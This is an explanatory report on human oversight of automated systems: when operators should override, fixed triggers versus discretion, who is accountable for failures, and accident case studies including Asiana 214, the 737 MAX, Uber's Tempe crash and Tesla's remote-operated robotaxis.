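The formula can show when waiting for more evidence is worthwhile. In the earlier example, suppose an operator sees one sign and waits for another. If the delay lowers q from 1 to 0.5, the second sign still justifies an override, because the 24% probability is well above the 7.4% threshold. If the delay lowers q to 0.1, the threshold rises to 29% and the override is no longer justified. In a study of remote ship monitoring, Saghafian and colleagues report that skilled operators are better at delaying unnecessary interventions. Part of that skill is presumably knowing how long they can wait.

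Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that an organisation sets in advance from those that an operator works out on the spot. When an operator has only three seconds to act, only the first kind is realistic, and training has to make the response automatic. A reviewer with a day to examine a job application has time to work out a response.

### Where the formula fails

The most obvious problem is that p may be unknown. The calculation above assumed one error per 1,000 actions, but a new system might make one in 10,000 or one in 100. With a single warning sign, p could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 15%, a range that includes the 3.8% threshold. Records of real overrides could narrow the range if someone establishes afterwards whether each override was right. There is no error rate to start from for a situation the system has never encountered.

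The formula also gives the wrong threshold if p and M overlap. Djulbegovic and colleagues use the example of blood clots. If doctors define the disease as having another clot and also count that clot as the harm, they count it twice. An operator can make a similar mistake. Suppose one error in ten causes harm worth 500 units and the rest cause none, so the average harm per error is 50. M should be 50 if p is the chance of any error, but 500 if p is the chance of a harmful error. Using 50 in the second case would make the threshold almost ten times too high.

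Warning signs are often correlated. The jump to 24% assumed that the two signs were independent. If low sun causes both, the second might appear in half of the correct actions that already show the first. The second sign then raises p only to 3.1%, still below the threshold, while the operator thinks the case is overwhelming. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* studies people who make this mistake with AI advice, treating it as new evidence when it rests largely on information they already had. In the paper's 2026 model, if the overlap is severe, a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone as soon as the AI is more capable than the person.

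Asking a second AI model to check the first may not provide independent evidence either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An operator learns more from a source that fails for different reasons, such as the raw video or a phone call to someone at the scene.

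Some harms should not be weighed against the effort of preventing them. Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity. A company could assign a small M to one lost interview and a large F to the recruiter's time, and under the formula many such rejections would then stand. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh benefits and harms by their own values, which is reasonable when the same person bears both. The applicant has no say in the values of M and F, and her right to fair treatment doesn't depend on how long a check takes.

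### Fixed triggers and discretion

One response is to write down in advance when someone must step in. The EU's AI Act does this for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The European Commission page shows an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

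Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a fuller set of triggers for software that runs power grids, building heating and traffic lights. An override follows when any of several measures crosses a limit:

- One group suffers at least 1.2 times as much harm as everyone else, relative to its needs.
- The predicted rate of hazardous events reaches one per 10,000 hours.
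- A group loses accessible service for 30 minutes within a day.

Service quality has separate limits that vary by service. Mushkani offers all these numbers as illustrations and wants each city to set its own.

The proposal also sets out who may pause the software and for how long. A duty engineer can pause it for up to four hours if there is an immediate safety risk. A municipal controller can pause it for 72 hours if a measure crosses its limit, and a civic board with community members can pause it for 30 days if the harm is serious or persistent. In each case the system switches to a fallback that engineers have already tested. Traffic lights, for example, change to a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle.

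In a simulated street grid, this fallback cut the median pedestrian wait from 90 to 56 seconds but added six seconds to the average vehicle delay. In a simulated power shortage, the original controller cut supply to customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.6 times as heavily as to others, relative to demand. The fallback lowered that ratio to 0.69 without changing the total cut, so other customers bore more of the shortage. All the data were synthetic, and the simulations did not test whether people would trigger the fallbacks at the right time.

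A fixed trigger spares the operator from estimating p under pressure. It also helps operators justify an override when their employer wants the system to keep running, which matters because productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues note. But a trigger responds only to what somebody chose to measure. In the traffic simulation the limit was a median wait of 60 seconds, so a median wait of 59 seconds would not activate it, and neither would a hazard missing from the list. Operators also cannot observe a rate of one event per 10,000 hours, so the trigger based on that rate depends on another model's prediction.

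Discretion covers the cases the list leaves out, though two operators may judge the same case differently. Mushkani's proposal sensibly keeps some discretion by letting the duty engineer act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. A good general rule is to require operators to act at the trigger and permit them to act earlier. They then need to memorise the triggers and practise on cases that fall just short of them.

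### Who has the last word

Permission to override means little if the software can reject the command, as the robotaxi companies say theirs can. They have a sound reason for this design, since the remote worker's video may be half a second old while the car's own sensor data is current. In the opposite design, the human's command always takes effect. The AI Act is closer to this design, because it requires that operators can disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output. This is also sound, because the software may be the part that has failed. If the delivery vehicle has not detected the woman at the kerb, its own data provides no basis for accepting a command to brake.

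The Austin school-bus case exposes a weakness in software that can reject advice. The car presumably requested help because its software was uncertain, so the software had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Such software can catch advice that contradicts what it perceives clearly, but few of its requests for help concern those things.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a way to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures. It compares how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and weights those errors by how serious they are and how common failures are. The better choice can differ from one command to the next, so neither the person nor the machine needs authority over every command. A vehicle could obey any command to slow down or pull over, but check commands to proceed against its own sensors.

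Some commands to proceed warrant a check by a second person. Driving past a stopped school bus could kill a child, whereas waiting for another assistant's answer takes perhaps a minute. The second assistant should answer without seeing the first reply, so the two judgements are as independent as possible.

Koopman argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That is the right test for a regulator, but operators also need to know the limits of their own control. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Operators should learn which of their commands the software can reject, and the screen should show any rejection immediately. Otherwise, an operator may believe that a vehicle is pulling over when it is still driving.

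## What operators must know about accountability

If the delivery vehicle creeps forward and hits a child, people will ask why the operator pressed Resume while mud covered the front sensor. The operator will have to answer, but so will the company that trained the operator and the engineers who let the screen show "Stopped" in several different states. Operators need to know in advance what they will answer for, because this affects what they should record, report and refuse.

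### Who answers to whom

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, keeping a log does not make operators accountable if nobody reads it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that the consequences can also be good, so praise for a well-judged override counts too.

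Wieringa applied this definition to algorithms in a review of more than 200 articles, which *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) summarises. Algorithmic accountability is "a networked account", in Wieringa's words as *Computer Says No* (2021) quotes them, because many people have to explain their own part at different stages of a system's life. For the delivery vehicle, the network might look like this:

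| Who answers | To whom | For what | By what standard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Supervisor or incident review | Pressing Resume | Training and operating procedures | Retraining, discipline or praise |
| Interface designer | Developer's safety review | Showing "Stopped" in several states | Design standards and test results | An order to redesign the screen |
| Operating company | Regulator or court | Training, staffing and the decision to run the vehicle | Law and permit conditions | A fine, damages or loss of the permit |

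*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) proposes a similar chart for teams that run drone swarms in disasters. For example, it makes the mission commander responsible for objectives and acceptable risk, and the operator responsible for monitoring and intervention. An operator who has seen such a chart knows which decisions belong to somebody else.

### Cause, blame, liability and explanation

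Helping to cause an accident is different from deserving blame for it, though people often confuse the two. If an operator presses Resume after a sensor fault and the system then collides with something because of it, the operator helped to cause the collision, whatever they knew at the time. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have known and done. If nobody had taught them what Resume does after a sensor fault, they deserve little.

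In many countries, an employer is legally liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Some operators can also be sued personally. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives the example of doctors, who are already subject to negligence and malpractice rules.

An operator can still have a duty to explain their actions when they are neither to blame nor liable. Only the operator can tell investigators what they noticed on the screen and why they pressed the button. Trainees who think explaining amounts to confessing will tend to say as little as possible, and the company may then never learn that the label misled them.

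### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers, including Andreas Matthias (2004), argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain harms. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) summarises Matthias's argument that a person can be responsible for what a system does only if they know how it behaves and can control it. A system that keeps learning from its surroundings may come to behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict or control. If it then does harm, nobody meets both conditions. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

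In practice, the gap gives everyone an excuse. Longo lists examples: the designers say they only built an early framework, the testers that they confirmed the system met its requirements, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operator that the system acted by itself.

The main objection to Matthias's argument is that people can know a system is unpredictable without being able to predict what it will do. Anyone who puts such a system on the road knows about that risk and decides whether to run it. His argument is therefore strongest when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of failure that occurred, which is probably uncommon. Calvert and colleagues also mention Danaher's more radical doubt about whether every harm needs a responsible human, but reply that the world does not currently work that way.

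Calvert and colleagues prefer to prevent the gap through design. They adopt a "tracing" condition, which requires at least one person involved in designing or operating a system to understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for it. This person need not be the operator.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the problem of accountability into four gaps. The first three are that there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision to the people around them, or no public body that explains it to citizens. The fourth arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. Training can do the most to close this fourth gap.

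### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system often takes the blame, which protects the organisations that built and chose the system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three technology companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief cited "sloppy" work and said that facial recognition had not failed, but also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Police leaders had chosen it for the US city with the largest share of Black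 residents, although such systems were known to do badly on Black faces. There was no responsibility gap, because people with knowledge and control are easy to identify.

One objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault. Green accepts that the Detroit investigators could have been more thorough. The test driver whom prosecutors charged after Uber's fatal crash in 2018 had reportedly been watching a television show on her phone. If "crumple zone" becomes a standard defence, operators could use it to excuse real negligence.

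One person's fault does not reduce another's. A reckless employer is just as reckless when the operator was also careless, so investigators can assess each person separately. Longo suggests distinguishing three kinds of operator failure. Someone who was overloaded or lacked the skill needs a lighter workload or more training. Someone who knowingly broke a sound rule may deserve discipline. If a competent operator reasonably disagreed with the rule, the organisation should reconsider it.

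### When it is fair to blame an operator

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that an operator must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- Causal power: the operator can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the operator knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
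- Self-control: the operator can choose an action and carry it out, which requires being awake, attentive and free to act.
- Fitting intentions: the operator wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

On this account, the first three (power, knowledge and self-control) together make a person morally responsible, though Sterz and colleagues warn against treating it as a blueprint for the law. It implies that an operator who lacks any of the three is neither an effective safeguard nor a fair target for blame, so a company cannot honestly present that person as a safeguard before an accident and then blame them afterwards.

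An operator can have formal authority to override a system but little power to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. It would be unfair to blame an adviser under such a ban for not overriding the algorithm.

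Operators' feelings of responsibility are an unreliable guide to how much power they had. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation came with a list of six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the rest, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

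People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, although none of them could have prevented the final crash. Designers could therefore make operators feel responsible by adding a button that does nothing. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options and say they give no real power. The opposite mistake also happens. Longo cites research on remote drone operators who felt remorse although they had broken no rule.

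A fair test of accountability has to examine an operator's earlier choices as well as the final seconds before a crash. Sterz and colleagues say that an operator lacks self-control, and the oversight fails, if watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A driver absorbed in a television show on her phone may know just as little about the danger at the moment of the crash, but she had power, knowledge and self-control when she picked up the phone.

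From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices, many of them wrong. EDPS says staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to stop bad notices, but volume targets turned their intentions away from protecting claimants. This seems too hard on the staff. If a target leaves them no time to examine a case, they also lack the knowledge to judge it, and the managers who set the target deserve more of the blame than they do.

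The public facts do not settle whether the remote assistant in Austin is to blame. The assistant clearly had power over what the car did, since it drove on after the assistant answered. Blame is fair if the video plainly showed flashing red lights and the assistant barely looked. If the picture was unclear, or the assistant had never learned what the signals meant, Waymo bears more of the responsibility.

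### Authority, records and refusal

Trainers can teach much of this through exercises. Operators should be able to say from memory which commands they may give alone, which need approval, and who takes over when a problem exceeds their authority. They should also know which demands on them are unreasonable. Calvert and colleagues warn that the law may give drivers of automated vehicles a responsibility they cannot realistically meet, because drivers can be slow to take over.

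Operators also need to learn to record their reasons. Longo recommends that records include the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, because a sensible decision can look foolish once the outcome is known. For the delivery vehicle, "Pressed Resume, collision" is nearly useless. A better entry would be "Screen showed Stopped, no fault message visible, nobody in camera view, waited ten seconds, pressed Resume." From this, investigators can see what the operator checked and that the fault message was missing.

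Record-keeping rules can distort operators' decisions. Sterz and colleagues expect that feeling accountable could make operators more attentive, and an experiment with simulated flights supports this. But they also warn that operators who must file a report after every override may accept a bad output to avoid the report. One remedy is to ask operators for their reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where they agreed with the system. *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines more generally how record-keeping for accountability reshapes the oversight it is meant to support. For example, operators who fill in a form with a fixed set of boxes may learn to look only for the things it lists.

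Operators also need to report near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but did not. If an operator presses Resume while a sensor is muddy and the lane happens to be empty, the event will not appear in the accident statistics. Calvert and colleagues count systematic reporting of all incidents among the reasons for aviation's very low accident rate. People report their own mistakes only if they expect fair treatment, so trainees should learn exactly what the organisation will and will not punish.

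Refusing an impossible assignment is probably the hardest of these skills to practise, but putting the problem in numbers helps. Suppose a manager asks a reviewer to check 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can do at most 96. The reviewer can then write to the manager that 96 decisions will get a proper check and that nobody should describe the other 304 as reviewed.

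The manager may still insist, so operators should know where else they can take a concern and what whistleblower protections they have. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes these protections as part of the system of remedies around the EU's AI Act. Only the employer can make it safe for operators to use what a course teaches them about refusing.

### Unfair treatment that single cases hide

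An operator may also have to answer for unfairness that no single case reveals. Suppose software screens 1,000 job applications, 800 from one group and 200 from another. It wrongly rejects 4% of the larger group (32 people) and 9% of the smaller group (18 people), for an overall rate of 5% (50 people). A manager who sees only the overall rate has no reason to suspect that applicants from the smaller group are more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected.

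A reviewer who sees five cases a day is no better placed. In a month of 20 working days, about 80 of the reviewer's cases will come from the larger group and 20 from the smaller. Even a reviewer who recognises every wrong rejection would find, on average, about three in the larger group and two in the smaller, so the problem would look slightly bigger in the larger group. In about 28% of months, chance alone would make the smaller group's error rate look the same as or lower than the larger group's.

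Someone who checks all 1,000 decisions can see the difference. If the software treated both groups equally, chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one batch in 100. Laux therefore suggests that an auditor of hospital AI may need advanced statistical training more than a full medical education. When there are too many decisions to check each one, EDPS recommends drawing samples that can reveal different effects on different groups, since a small group may otherwise hardly appear in the sample.

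If 320 people in the larger group and 180 in the smaller were suitable for the job, the software wrongly rejected 10% of the suitable applicants in both groups, despite the gap. An auditor has to decide which comparison matters and explain why.

When a system rejects an applicant after penalising a career break for parental leave, the operator has good reason to ask for error rates by group, the number of people in each group, and how wrong rejections were identified. Operators can also tell applicants how to complain. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* notes that the AI Act lets affected people complain to the authorities and obtain an explanation of decisions that significantly affect their rights.

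Recognising unfairness may not be enough to make people act on it. EDPS describes experiments in which the EU's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Teaching people to spot discrimination will probably achieve little if their employer rewards them for ignoring it.

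### Oversight as cover for a bad system

Green argues more broadly that requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms and found two flaws in them. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, because they defer to wrong advice and often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. Second, the policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise face more resistance.

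One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court worried about errors and bias but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's concerns about errors and bias still apply. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable.

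The first flaw does not apply equally to every operator. Green's evidence mainly concerns people who receive predictions or advice, and a test driver who brakes for a visible pedestrian has a much clearer task. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. The second flaw is harder to answer, because leaders can avoid accountability by pointing to a good operator as easily as to a poor one.

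Green would move the main burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Laux accepts much of this and goes further, arguing that institutions should assume that overseers will sometimes lack skill or have bad incentives, as democracies already do with elections, courts and juries. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* likewise treats distrust as useful when proper oversight gives people a way to act on it.

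Laux proposes six principles. Organisations should justify their oversight, rotate auditors so they do not grow too close to the companies they check, and have several people share decisions. No single oversight body should hold too much power, people harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it, and the public should be able to see how oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. Rotation makes auditors more independent, but they may leave just as they become good at the job. Laux also doubts that two people are enough for a group to judge better than its members, and would add a third. Whether two are enough depends on the decision rule. Suppose a car may pass a school bus only when two assistants separately agree. If each wrongly says yes in 2% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 2,500.

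Laux expects all six principles to improve overseers' incentives but is much less sure that they will improve overseers' competence. Both expectations come from democratic theory, not from trials. The demand for evidence is the most direct answer to Green. If a published test showed that reviewers catch three errors in ten, an agency would find it very hard to present them as a safeguard.

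## What accident investigations show

Published tests of human oversight are rare, so much of the evidence about how it fails comes from accidents. Investigators can often reconstruct an accident second by second because aircraft and test cars record control inputs, alarms and sometimes the operator's face.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the accident partly to the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The autothrottle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

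Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal approach path. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". But the autopilot was set to an altitude above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control the aircraft's speed. He then pointed the nose down.

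At 500 feet, the aircraft had just slowed to the correct speed of 137 knots, but its engines were still at idle and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. It would reach the ground in 25 seconds at that rate. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by this height, so the crew should have broken off the landing and climbed away. They continued, even as the lights beside the runway showed that they were getting too low. At about 200 feet, they realised that they were low and slow. According to NTSB slides on the accident, the monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and then added power, too late for the aircraft to climb.

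The simplest override was to push the thrust levers forward, which any of the pilots knew how to do. A less obvious one was to have both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering, switched off at once. This would have made the autothrottle control speed again, but the 777's manuals did not mention it, and the crew never had both switches off at once.

The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777, and the monitoring pilot was on his first flight as an instructor. Neither Boeing's documentation nor Asiana's training had described the automation adequately, and the airline discouraged flying by hand in normal service. The NTSB put the crew's errors first in its statement of probable cause and listed the documentation and training as contributing factors. Asiana placed more weight on the design. It argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up even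 in HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014).

Better lessons on HOLD might have prevented this mode error, and the NTSB thought more practice in manual flying would most likely have helped the pilot notice the falling speed. But a crew that obeyed the 500-foot rule would have been safe without understanding HOLD, so practice in breaking off a landing is at least as valuable as a lesson on the autothrottle. Training could not fix the low-speed alarm, which Boeing had designed for cruising flight and which gave too little warning near the ground. The complexity of the modes was also a design problem, and the NTSB recommended both simplifying them and improving training.

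### The Boeing 737 MAX

Asiana's pilots misunderstood a system that their training had covered badly. A system called MCAS caused two 737 MAX crashes, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training with US regulators' agreement. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s and their pilots could switch to the new model after a short computer course.

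MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which stopped other automatic movements of the tail, did not stop MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots' instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

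The crew could have overridden the system with two switches beside the thrust levers, which cut power to the motor that moves the tail. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the previous evening and landed safely. But that crew's maintenance entry left out both the stall warning and the switches, according to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

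Boeing had reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because an unwanted activation would look like a familiar fault with a memorised procedure, and they would respond within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of crews' responses simulated the movement of the tail but not the alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off. A developer whose safety case depends on a response time should measure it with ordinary operators and realistic alarms.

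After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told crews to use the cut-out switches. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did so on 10 March 2019, after another false sensor reading. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the hand wheel that moves the tail without electricity. They switched the electricity back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

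The second crash shows the limits of a written bulletin. Practising the procedure in a simulator, with the alarms sounding and the speed rising, might have taught the Ethiopian crew to reduce power early. But even a well-trained crew would have had to get everything right within minutes, while the system could keep acting on one faulty sensor. When US regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, they required simulator training for pilots and changes to MCAS, which now compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

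In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the US government by misleading the regulator about MCAS, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. In March 2022, a jury acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot accused of deceiving the regulator. After a later settlement with Boeing, a judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the government's request.

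### Uber's test car in Tempe

When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018, its operator knew how the car worked but was not watching the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at 45 mph at night on a lit street in Tempe, Arizona. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

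| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving itself | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and a cyclist, without predicting her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
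| About 1 second | Leaves the response to the operator | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The operator could take over the steering and brakes at any time. The car was roughly 110 metres from the woman when it first detected her. A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have stopped in about 90 metres. In the dark, a human might not have seen her that early, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the time this operator looked up, the car was less than 20 metres from the woman.

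Phone records showed that the test driver was streaming a television show, and the video showed her looking down for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the automated system as factors, so more training on how the car worked would not have helped. Training about complacency might have helped, though she presumably already knew that she had to watch the road.

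Uber's staffing and design choices made a lapse by the operator both more likely and more dangerous. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining operator. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving, and had designed that software not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it. The software therefore relied on the operator when she had the least time to act. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems on.

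The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Only the operator faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her case resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although she was also at fault. The NTSB's findings could not settle who was to blame, since the agency does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

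### Tesla's remote operators

An operator can be right to intervene and still cause an accident by intervening badly. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin had stopped at the side of a street and would not move, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the stationary car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both accounts are from Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, which paraphrases Tesla's filings with NHTSA.

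A third collision followed in Houston in May 2026. A remote operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

The cars needed help, so these were not false overrides, but stepping in carried its own risk. The operators were working from video, without the feel of the car, and Electrek also cites delay in the mobile connection as a difficulty. At 9 mph, a car travels about two metres in half a second, which is enough to turn a near miss into a scrape, but a delay of that length does not by itself explain driving over a kerb into a fence.

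Tesla's short narratives do not describe the operators' training. Practice at steering with delayed video would be an obvious start. Operators could also learn to ask the person in the car what is ahead, and to stop whenever part of the path is out of view. Practice would not help an operator see the stump hidden in grass. For cases like that, a company could instead send someone to the site, or allow only very limited movements, as Waymo does with its 2 mph tool. Tesla's reason for remote driving is to move a badly placed car quickly, without waiting for field staff or emergency responders, according to Samaa TV's *Tesla robotaxis involved in two remotely operated crashes in Texas*.

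Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving probably kept the damage small. At higher speeds, a driver's override can be fatal. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the Autopilot driver-assistance system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

Remote control may matter more as vehicles are built without manual controls. Tesla's Cybercabs began commercial service in September 2026 without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so a passenger cannot simply drive a stuck one away.

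The official data make it hard to tell who was driving. Until May 2026, Tesla withheld every crash narrative as confidential, which hid the remote operators' part in the two Austin collisions. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's data, counts five collisions under remote control among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. For two of the five, Tesla did not record a remote operator in the driver field, so a search of that field alone would miss them. This fits Electrek's finding that the Houston report was the first to use the code for a remote operator.

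Tesla also listed its automated system as engaged in all five. This may be because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers any crash in which the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, has asked NHTSA to record the level of automation immediately before impact and to separate remote driving from remote assistance. Both changes would make it easier to hold the right people to account. The public data currently identify the company but not the operator, because NHTSA removes personal information.

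### The limits of accident evidence

Crash reports alone cannot show how often remote interventions end in collisions, because an intervention that goes well does not produce a report. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) repeats the point, but the same would be true of any company's crash reports. Calculating a collision rate requires the total number of remote takeovers, which Tesla does not publish. Five collisions in 500 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%.

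Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. Motorhead found no collisions during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Since Waymo's staff do not normally drive its cars remotely, the absence of such crashes does not show how well they would do it. It does support the idea that a company can avoid this kind of accident by not using remote driving.

NHTSA's crash figures also depend on what companies report. The agency publishes the reports largely as it receives them, warns that early versions may be incomplete, and does not adjust the counts for fleet size or miles driven. According to NHTSA (2025), the agency opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports in August 2025, and Tesla said the delays came from a data-collection problem that the company had fixed.

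Successful interventions are missing from accident investigations too. The Lion Air crew who landed safely appear in the official record mainly because the next flight crashed. If 99 crews notice that the autothrottle is in HOLD and push the levers forward, but the hundredth doesn't and crashes, investigators will study only the crash, so they cannot learn how often crews fail or whether the 99 had better training.

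Investigators cannot rerun an accident with one thing changed. The NTSB listed four elements of the probable cause of the Asiana crash and five contributing factors, including fatigue. Better training might have prevented the crash, or it might have made no difference to a tired crew. Only an experiment that gives similar operators different training can separate the effect of training from those of other factors.

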